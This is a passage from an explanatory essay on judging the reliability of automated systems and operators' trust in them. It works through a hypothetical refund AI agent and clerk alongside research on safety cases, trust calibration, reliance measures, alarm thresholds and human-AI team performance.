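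Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had eased the shortage of test time but left doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results is right.

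Past success with similar systems is also evidence of reliability, but weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked in all n earlier projects, someone with no other information should put its chance of working again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, that is 10/11, which leaves about a 9% chance of failure.

Making a disaster impossible is often easier than proving that it is rare. For example, a few lines of code could send every refund above 500 dollars to the clerk, so the agent could no longer pay an 8,000-dollar claim, although the clerk still could. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the same approach for dangerous plants, with separate safety mechanisms so that nobody has to rely on one complex program being almost perfect.

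A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The refund firm might claim that disastrous errors will cost it less than 10,000 dollars a year, and support this with the payment limit, tests showing that the limit works, and a month of records. A reviewer could challenge each step, for instance by asking whether a fraudster could split one large refund claim into 20 small ones. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, then uses their crash record to check that decision. A safety case makes assumptions visible, but they may still be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini expect a combination of evidence to support only slightly stronger claims than its parts do separately.

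Some uncertainty will remain when a system goes into use. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes early release as a gamble, because it could make the cars improve faster and save more lives, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

### Updates, new conditions and shared faults

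The rule of three applies only to the system that produced the record. If the agent's supplier updates its language model every month, the firm never has more than 30,000 requests for the current version, so it can never get the bound below one in 10,000 from its record alone. Most updates probably make the agent better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that only another long run without failure can rule out a bad fix.

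Waymo's figures combine all its software versions since the service began. Waymo argues that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that dividing the data by version would leave too little to analyse. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it can't show that the latest version is as safe as the average. Waymo relies on the tests it runs before each release to check that.

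A record also covers only the conditions in which the system operated. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and the cities it covers get little snow. The refund agent's month without failures might not include the Christmas rush.

The 30,000 requests may not be independent. Suppose the agent makes disastrous errors only on days when the fraud-checking service is down. The relevant sample size is then the number of days, and 30 days without an outage is compatible with an outage rate of one day in ten.

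Faults that every copy of a system shares are also dangerous, because the rule of three limits only how often failures happen on average, and a shared fault can cause many at once. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but a bad update can put the same fault in a whole fleet overnight. If a fraudster discovers a phrase that makes the refund agent approve anything, they can use it hundreds of times before morning, and running ten copies of the agent provides no protection. A daily limit on the agents' total payouts would contain the loss, even if nobody had foreseen the fault.

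## Does the operator's trust match what the system can do?

Knowing where the agent fails helps the firm only if the clerk expects those failures. Trust calibration is how well the operator's trust matches the system's capability. The match can be perfect on average even if the operator trusts the system far too much in some cases and far too little in others.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 daily requests are simple returns and 200 are disputed charges, where a customer denies agreeing to a payment. The agent gets 95% of the returns right and 70% of the disputes. These groups overlap only partly with the 800 requests the agent is confident about and the 200 it doubts. The clerk knows only the overall figure of 90% and expects the agent to be that accurate on both returns and disputes.

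| Kind of request | Requests a day | Errors the agent makes | Errors the clerk expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| Disputed charges | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The clerk expects the right number of errors but is wrong about which requests they will occur in. If the firm has the clerk decide 200 requests a day by hand, and the clerk sees no reason to prefer one kind, about 160 of them will be simple returns. The agent and the clerk then make 90 errors in total, the same as when the firm picks 200 requests at random. If the clerk takes the 200 disputes instead, and disputes are no harder for the clerk than returns, the agent makes 40 errors and the clerk makes 10, so the total falls to 50 for the same amount of work.

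### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. The refund clerk overtrusts the agent by 20 percentage points on disputes and distrusts it by 5 on returns. There are four times as many returns as disputes, so the two errors cancel when averaged over all of these cases.

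Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. A clerk who expected 91% on returns and 88% on disputes would be right that disputes are harder, but would still have poor resolution, because the real gap is 25 points and the clerk expected only three.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the clerk has a separate opinion of the agent for each kind of request. With high temporal specificity, the clerk's trust changes as the agent's reliability changes from day to day. A clerk without temporal specificity would trust the agent as much as usual in the week when a new kettle arrives and the agent starts getting requests about it wrong.

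Lee and See also sort the information that trust rests on into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A clerk who knows only the agent's record has no reason to expect errors on disputes until the agent makes some, but one who also knows that the agent can't contact the customer's bank could predict them. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of the three kinds of information tends to be volatile. Trust can also start before there is any record. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

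### Ways of measuring trust

The best-known questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, asks people to rate 12 statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". It measures a general attitude, including suspicions that accuracy figures would not reveal. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. A high score may therefore overstate how much operators trust a system, but the bias matters less when comparing two groups who fill in the same form.

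Expert reviewers for a database of human–robot interaction scales at George Mason University note that Jian and colleagues tested single words while developing the questionnaire, but the finished version consists of statements. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Researchers also use other questionnaires, which may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the 2000 questionnaire with one adapted to fit Lee and See's framework and concluded that they measure different constructs.

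Even a flawless questionnaire would have trouble measuring calibration, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any percentage of correct decisions. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking operators how likely the system is to be right next time. The clerk's "90%" is such an estimate, and the firm can compare it with the agent's record. But the estimate leaves out part of what Lee and See mean by trust, because two clerks might both expect 90% and one might still be unwilling to let the agent handle a large payment.

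A single rating also misses changes in trust, however the question is worded. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task. In each trial they picked out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and rated their trust in the aid. Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation if the person's final answer was also wrong. The aid had made the same mistake either way, so the ratings partly reflected whether the person's final answer was right. Frequent ratings show when trust changes, but they interrupt the work and may make people think about the system more than they otherwise would.

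Data on behaviour is easier to collect. Researchers count how often people accept a system's output, how often they switch to its answer, or how closely they watch it. These measures capture what people do when something is at stake, but trust is only one cause of that behaviour. For example, a clerk may accept the system's decision because the queue is long.

Measuring physiological signals avoids interrupting people or asking them to describe their own attitudes. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which people's skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose before they made choices they had not yet recognised as risky. A similar signal might reveal a clerk's unease about the agent before the clerk could explain it. But an angry customer on the telephone could produce the same signal, and other physiological signals are similarly ambiguous. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building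 the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, mention a system that used brainwaves to decide when to adjust an operator's workload, which is different from trust.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

In 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray published the classic experiments on how trust affects reliance. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Faults appeared during the runs, and the operators repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in doing the job by hand.

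Trust mattered mainly in comparison with self-confidence. Operators tended to take manual control when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation, and to leave it on automatic when they trusted it and lacked confidence in themselves. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on the plant. In the second, a statistical model using trust and self-confidence explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

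That is a strong result for a study of behaviour, but the result doesn't depend on the ratings alone, because the model also included each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control. The third experiment makes the finding more convincing, because the model worked again with different faults and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored a controller more often when they didn't trust it, so low trust has a use even when the operator leaves the automation on.

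If people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves, an error in either can mislead them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation's performance was a copy of each person's own, yet people were more confident in themselves than in the automation. The refund clerk and the agent are both right on 95% of simple returns. A clerk who believed their own accuracy was 99% would have a reason to take those requests back, and the firm would pay for hours of work that didn't make decisions more accurate.

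### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray found that a fault didn't change trust all at once. Most of the drop came immediately and the rest followed over later trials, and recovery was gradual too. Lee and See describe this with a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves towards a new level at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If trust starts at T₀ and is heading for C, then after time t it is

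T = C + (T₀ − C) × e^(−t/τ)

where the time constant τ sets how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose the clerk expects 90%, the agent's accuracy drops to 70%, and τ is five working days. The clerk will expect about 77% after one week and 73% after two. A shorter time constant means higher temporal specificity, though a clerk who reacted to every single error would mostly be following chance.

The equation is a simplification, since trust depends on the kind of failure as well as how long ago it happened. Lee and See conclude from several experiments that a system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its typical behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to work around the constant one. People even rely on faulty automation if they know what the fault is. Telling the clerk "the agent is bad at disputes" could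 therefore preserve trust in its handling of returns better than letting the clerk discover the errors one by one.

When a system starts out unreliable and then improves, operators trust it less than its later performance warrants. Operators who expect perfection may abandon a system when they find that it makes mistakes. Estimates of the level of reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists.

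Lost trust returns slowly partly because trust affects what operators see. In the simulated plant, an operator who switched a pump to manual could no longer watch the automatic controller run it, and so couldn't discover that it had improved. Trust recovered only partly after the faults ended. Lee and See think this loop also explains why people differ so much. Someone slightly more trusting at the start switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly more doubtful leaves it off and never sees it work. The refund clerk may be better able to notice improvement, because the agent can keep suggesting decisions while the clerk makes them.

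People who are inclined to trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Choosing supervisors for their suspicion of machines might therefore be a mistake.

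### One assistant, several tasks

When one controller in the simulated plant failed, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Trust that distinguishes between components in this way has high functional specificity. Such distinctions are harder to make with an AI assistant, because the same system does many jobs through the same interface.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct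 answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried their expectations from one task to the next. When their belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it started 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they think a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over is reasonable when an assistant is unfamiliar. It becomes a problem if people don't correct their expectations quickly.

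They corrected it slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule would require. Under this rule, a belief m should change after the t-th answer by

(f − m) ÷ (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n₀ is how firmly the person held the original belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Someone who expected 80% as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers should drop by 0.8 ÷ 10, or 8 points, after one error. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would take this person to 76% instead of 72%.

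The researchers calculated n₀ by asking participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their minds, so people moved less than their own predictions implied. The exact fraction is uncertain because many of these predictions failed the quality checks, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 changes of belief from 7,200 trials. Errors in the remaining predictions would also tend to make people look slower to learn than they were. But looser checks gave almost the same result.

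Beliefs also predicted delegation. In the model that included both ratings, people whose belief in the AI was 20 points higher had about 1.5 times the odds of delegating, while those with 20 points more self-confidence had odds about a quarter lower. Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant influence, but the two effects are fairly close in size. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern three decades earlier.

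The refund clerk would probably learn more slowly than these participants, who saw the right answer within moments of every decision. The clerk might never find out that the agent had wrongly approved a disputed charge. Most requests are also simple returns, which the agent handles well, so these would mainly shape the clerk's overall impression. The firm could counter this by showing the clerk the agent's record separately for each kind of request, which Biswas and colleagues recommend for AI assistants generally.

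### Rival definitions of appropriate trust

Researchers agree that operators should trust a system appropriately, but they disagree on what that means. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Some defined appropriate trust as a match between the system's perceived and actual performance. Others required the person to have justified beliefs about the system. One defined it as the share of tasks on which people followed the system when it was right or didn't follow it when it was wrong, which equals the accuracy of their final decisions.

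Mehrotra and colleagues sort the definitions by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions, and place appropriate trust among the beliefs. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. They give the example of a driver who wrongly doubts an accurate satellite navigation system but still acts correctly, following it because she doesn't know the way.

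The refund clerk could be in the same position if the firm's rules required the clerk to decide every disputed charge by hand. The clerk would then handle disputes properly while still expecting the agent to get 90% of them right. The clerk's trust would be appropriate under a definition based on actions but not under one based on beliefs. The difference would matter if the firm dropped the rule, because the clerk might then let the agent decide disputes.

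Some researchers call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A clerk who expects 90% because of a polished sales presentation is right by luck. If an update reduced the agent to 80%, the clerk would still expect 90%. A firm can therefore learn more by checking whether trust changes when the system does than by comparing trust with performance once.

### The objection that calibration only measures reliance

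Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way. A typical study varies a system's accuracy and counts how often people go along with it. If so, many findings about trust are really about behaviour, and the clerk with the long queue would count as trusting the system.

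This is true of some studies but not of the whole field. In Mehrotra and colleagues' review, nearly 40% of the papers measured trust by asking people about it, about 26% used behaviour alone, and nearly 20% used both. The rest had no such study of users. The review ends in 2022, so practice may have changed since. Biswas and colleagues, at least, recorded beliefs and delegation separately on every trial, which let them show that one predicted the other. Counting reliance is also the right way to find out whether people follow a system's advice when it is correct, but it is a mistake to call the result trust.

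Benk and Sokol's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that measuring calibration requires someone to know which of the system's outputs were correct. They accept that this is possible for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In large-world problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want, so there may be no correct answer to compare with. Using the system can also change what people want, and therefore the standard for judging it.

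Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics alone won't solve the field's problem. A framework by Guo and colleagues, for example, compares people's reliance with the best possible use of the same information, but Benk and Sokol say it works only once somebody has settled what counts as a good outcome. They object that researchers have extended a method designed for industrial automation to medical, legal and personal decisions without checking that it fits, but they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

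Simple returns are close to a small-world problem, since the firm knows its deadline, the price and usually the condition of the goods. Disputed charges are further from one, because nobody may ever establish whether the customer agreed to a payment. The agent's 70% then partly measures how often it agrees with whoever re-decided the case. A clerk who has read thousands of the agent's refusals may also come to see its strictness as normal, and would then rate the agent as more accurate even though it had not changed.

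The firm can still find out whether the clerk's expectations are far off. Each month, it could ask the clerk how many of the next 100 returns and the next 100 disputes the agent will get right, then compare the answers with the agent's accuracy on a random sample of decisions that someone outside the team has redone. A sample of 20 decisions a day would include about four disputes, or 80 in 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the agent's accuracy on disputes to within about 10 percentage points, so the firm could tell that the clerk's estimate of 90% was wrong, but not whether the true figure was 65% or 75%.

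## Does the operator follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

Even a clerk who knows exactly how accurate the agent is may follow it in the wrong cases. To check for this, the firm has to know what the clerk would have decided without the agent. Suppose the firm tests the clerk on 1,000 requests, which takes about two weeks. For each request, the clerk first approves or refuses it alone, then sees the agent's decision and can switch to it.

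| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's first decision right | 860 | 90 |
| Clerk's first decision wrong | 40 | 10 |

The agent's advice could correct the clerk in 40 cases and mislead the clerk in 90. The clerk accepts 30 of the 40 good corrections and rejects 63 of the 90 bad ones. Including the 860 cases that the clerk and agent each get right alone, the pair gets 860 + 30 + 63 = 953 right, compared with 950 for the clerk alone.

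### Why the agreement rate misleads

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of final decisions that match the system's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. The clerk and the agent agree on 870 of 1,000 requests before the clerk sees any advice. The clerk then switches to the agent's decision on 57 more, so the agreement fraction is 92.7%.

A clerk who resisted only 54 of the 90 bad corrections would have a higher agreement fraction, 93.6%, but would get only 944 requests right, fewer than the 950 the clerk gets without advice. Very different results can also have the same agreement fraction. If the 57 switches included all 40 good corrections, the pair would get 973 requests right, but if all 57 followed bad corrections, the pair would get 893 right.

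Many researchers instead report how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. The clerk's final decision matches the agent's on 890 of the 900 requests that the agent gets right, or 98.9%. But a clerk who never looked at the advice would still score 95.6%, because the clerk's own decision already matches the agent's on 860 of them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can tell whether a person used the advice well without knowing what the person would have decided alone.

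### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the system agree from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right

RSR = refusals of incorrect advice ÷ all cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong

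The clerk's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 30/40, or 0.75, and the clerk's relative self-reliance (RSR) is 63/90, or 0.70. Someone who always gives in to the system has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. A high score on one ratio is therefore good only if the other is also high.

Research groups use different terms for the same behavior. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of classifying the same decisions. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Over-reliance figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

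Whether a pair of scores is good enough depends on how often each party is right alone. The refund clerk gains 40 × RAIR correct decisions by following the agent's advice and loses 90 × (1 − RSR). At a RAIR of 0.75, the gain is 30, so the clerk has to resist more than 60 of the 90 bad corrections for the advice to help. Schemmer and colleagues give the corresponding test for beating the AI alone, which is easy for the clerk and agent to pass together because the agent alone gets only 900 decisions right.

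Even a test of 1,000 requests may be too small. The clerk made 30 changes for the better and 27 for the worse, a gap of 3. If good and bad changes were equally likely, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 either way, so the firm couldn't be confident that the advice helped. It could be more confident that the clerk was missing many bad corrections.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an online experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. For about half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

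| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The RSR of 0.72 may simply mean that people rarely changed their minds, though Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People who saw only the advice switched in 30% of cases where it would have corrected them and 28% where it misled them, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. With highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%, which suggests that people distinguished slightly better. However, the rise in RAIR from 30% to 39% was only borderline significant, and neither group was significantly more accurate with the advice than without it.

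People who said they trusted the AI more followed more of both its good and its bad advice (a higher RAIR and a lower RSR).

The task was unusually hard, since people do barely better than chance on these reviews. A clerk with years of experience might recognise bad advice more easily. Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding before seeing the advice may make people cling to their own answer. They cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard. A firm that tests its clerk this way will therefore probably underestimate how many bad decisions the clerk accepts on an ordinary day, when the agent's answer is already on the screen. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead predicting the first decision from cases that people decided without advice. This leaves the work undisturbed, but the prediction adds its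 own errors.

### What the operator could have known

RAIR and RSR are scored on the outcome of each decision, so an operator who follows advice that has a 97% chance of being right counts as over-reliant in the 3% of cases where it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should instead compare people with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information.

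Suppose the clerk can see the agent's stated confidence, which is 97% on 800 requests and 62% on 200. The clerk is right 95% of the time in both groups. If four of the ten requests that the agent and clerk both get wrong are in the 97% group, the 130 disagreements divide as follows.

| Agent's stated confidence | Only the agent right | Only the clerk right |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 36 | 20 |
| 62% | 4 | 70 |

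If confidence is the only clue, the best policy is to follow the agent in the 56 confident disagreements and overrule it in the other 74. This gets 860 + 36 + 70 = 966 requests right. An operator who always followed this policy would have a RAIR of 0.90 and an RSR of 0.78, and would still accept 20 bad corrections. Schemmer and colleagues also expect that nobody will reach 1 on both ratios, because some errors can't be recognized as errors.

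Guo and colleagues call the ideal operator's result the rational benchmark. Their baseline is the result of whichever party does better alone, which here is the clerk, with 950 correct decisions. The agent's advice could add at most 16 more, and the clerk gained three of them.

The clerk's shortfall relative to the ideal operator has two parts. The first, reliance loss, comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The clerk followed the agent in 57 of the 130 disagreements, and the ideal operator would have done so in 56, so reliance loss accounts for only about one decision of the shortfall. The second, discrimination loss, comes from following the system in the wrong cases, and accounts for the other 12. Telling this clerk to trust the agent more, or to trust it less, would hardly help. Making the agent's confidence prominent on the screen would help more.

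The clerk who got 944 right followed the agent too often, in 66 disagreements. Even an ideal operator who had to follow it that often would get only about 957 right. So about nine of the 22 lost decisions come from following the agent too often, and about 13 from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

Without this division, results can seem to contradict each other. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as following it too much. People who can't tell good advice from bad can do both. A simple count of errors also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the person and the AI were almost equally likely to be right or one was far more likely.

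The weak point of this approach is that someone has to decide what the operator could have known. If the complaints contain clues that a careful clerk would notice, the true benchmark is above 966, and some of the 20 errors counted as unavoidable are the clerk's fault. The firm could use the two ratios to describe what the clerk does and the benchmark to judge how much better the clerk could reasonably do.

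### Alarms and silence

Many systems give no advice until they detect a problem. Researchers assess them with signal detection theory, which separates how well a detector distinguishes two conditions from how readily it raises an alarm. The refund agent is such a detector if it flags its 200 low-confidence decisions and lets the other 800 through.

| | Agent's decision wrong | Agent's decision right |
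|---|---|---|
| Flag | 76 hits | 124 false alarms |
| No flag | 24 misses | 776 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 76/100, or 76%, and the false alarm rate is 124/900, or about 14%. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the refund agent, d′ is 0.71 + 1.09, or about 1.8. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0, and Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a d′ of 5 as nearly perfect.

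The threshold is how much evidence the detector needs before it raises an alarm. Designers can usually change it, but doing so doesn't make the detector more sensitive, so fewer misses mean more false alarms. At the same d′, a stricter threshold that flagged only 5% of correct decisions would cut false alarms from 124 to 45 but raise misses from 24 to 44. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm.

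A larger share of alarms are false when problems are rarer. Schuler ran an experiment in which 125 students supervised a simulated drone with the help of a threat alarm whose hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same throughout. When half the scenes contained a threat, 67% of alarms were right, and silence was right 75% of the time. When a tenth of the scenes contained a threat, those figures were 18% and 96%. The students adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately.

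Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean leaving things alone when there is no alarm, which is narrower than the usual sense of following a system. The refund clerk complies by opening the flagged files and relies by leaving the other 800 unopened. Because only 38% of the flags are right, the clerk may start to ignore them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. If customers keep reporting errors that the agent didn't flag, the clerk may start opening unflagged files too, which takes time from other work.

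The evidence only partly supports the resulting prediction that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance on silence. Schuler describes a 2007 simulated-flight experiment by Dixon and others, which tested an aid that was right 60% of the time and whose errors were either all misses or all false alarms. Misses affected how people responded to silence, but false alarms affected how they responded to both alarms and silence. People whose aid gave false alarms also did worse at keeping the aircraft on track than people with no aid.

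Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite effect on flying. Their student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft, with an alert that was right 75% of the time. The alert made ten misses and ten false alarms per session of 80 aircraft in one experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in another. Pilots complied less when there were more false alarms, but they identified conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. They may have felt free to concentrate on flying while the alert was silent.

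The two results may be compatible. Dixon's aid raised an alarm on 80% of harmless events, while Wickens and Colcombe's did so on 47%. When an alert is nearly always sounding, operators can rarely rely on its silence. Setting the threshold to allow more false alarms may therefore help up to a point, and the best setting depends on what else the operator has to do.

People also ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Schuler summarises four experiments in a simulated chemical plant that Manzey and others published in 2014. When most alarms were false, people ignored many of them if they couldn't verify them, but far fewer if they could look at the underlying information. When their other work became more demanding, they began ignoring alarms again. A clerk with a long queue may therefore skip the flagged files even if opening one takes a single click.

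### Is 70% reliability enough?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined studies of people who used imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms, to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. Schuler reports that they used 35 data points from 20 studies. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better with the aid, significantly worse, or neither, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Aids were more likely to help than harm above that reliability, and the reverse below it.

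The figure became a popular rule of thumb, but later work makes it look much less firm. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether an air traffic warning system was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They counted 16 studies in the original synthesis, not 20, dropped several that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was statistically significant.

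Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the estimated crossing point was 65% reliability, below which an aid makes performance worse. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much aids helped. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

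Individual results differ widely at similar levels of reliability. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance on an artificial search task. In a simulation of unmanned aircraft, an aid that was right 80% of the time made performance slightly worse, although not significantly. Ranking these two aids by reliability alone would put the less helpful one first.

Reliability is also a misleading measure of an alarm when problems are rare. The refund agent's flagging is correct 85% of the time, counting both the 76 hits and the 776 correct rejections. An agent that never flagged anything would be correct 90% of the time but useless. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the air traffic system. The system passed the 65% threshold when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none. As alternatives, they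 tried hit rates, false alarm rates and the share of alarms that were right, but found no dependable relationship between any of these and performance.

Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 studies found a threshold in people's behaviour that resembles the 70% rule. As alarms became more accurate, people checked them less often and followed them without checking more often. Following without checking became more common than checking once about 70% of alarms were right. For silence, the threshold was about 60%. Schuler concludes that people check roughly when they should. This seems too strong, because the data on checking came from only three studies of alarms and two of silence, and because Schuler's 70% is the accuracy of alarms alone, whereas Wickens and Dixon's is the accuracy of all of an aid's responses.

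The costs of errors and of checking also affect when people should check. Schuler presents a rule, proposed by Yang, for an operator who can always find out the truth by checking. If p is the chance that an alarm is right, checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss) < p < 1 − cost of checking ÷ (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

The operator should ignore the alarm below this range and act without checking above it. If the four values are equal and a check costs half as much as each, the range runs from 25% to 75%. The refund flags, which are right 38% of the time, fall inside it. Cheaper checks widen the range, so no single threshold can work for every job.

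### People with an aid against the better of the two alone

A system can make an operator more accurate even when the two together are less accurate than the system alone. Researchers therefore often compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, and call the result complementary performance when the pair beats both.

On average, combinations of people and AI have failed this test. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, their business school, reports that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work. Combinations were also more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI.

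Reluctance to change one's mind may explain part of that last result. Ignoring advice does much more harm when the adviser is better. Suppose the refund clerk had the same ratios as the people who saw only advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. The pair would get about 937 requests right, 13 fewer than the clerk alone. If the agent were the better party, so that only the agent was right in 90 cases and only the clerk in 40, the pair would get about 916 right with the same ratios, 34 fewer than the agent alone.

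Firms may still have good reason to combine people and AI despite this average. Comparing the pair with the better of the two sets a demanding standard, and a firm often has to test both to learn which is better. Many of the experiments also fixed how the work was shared, so they can't show what a better arrangement would achieve. And a pair that is slightly less accurate than an expert may still be worth using if it saves most of the expert's time.

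Even the latest of these experiments came out more than three years ago. Current models are far more capable, so people probably outperform AI on fewer tasks now. If the earlier pattern still holds, people who overrule AI will now make the result worse more often. But newer systems may give better explanations or show more accurate confidence, which would make their errors easier to recognise. The average from 2020 to 2023 doesn't show which effect is larger.

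For the refund firm, selective handoff works better than showing the clerk the agent's advice on every request. With advice, the clerk still has to decide all 1,000 requests, and the pair gets 953 right. Selective handoff gets 966 right with a fifth of the clerk's work.

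## How much control should be handed over?

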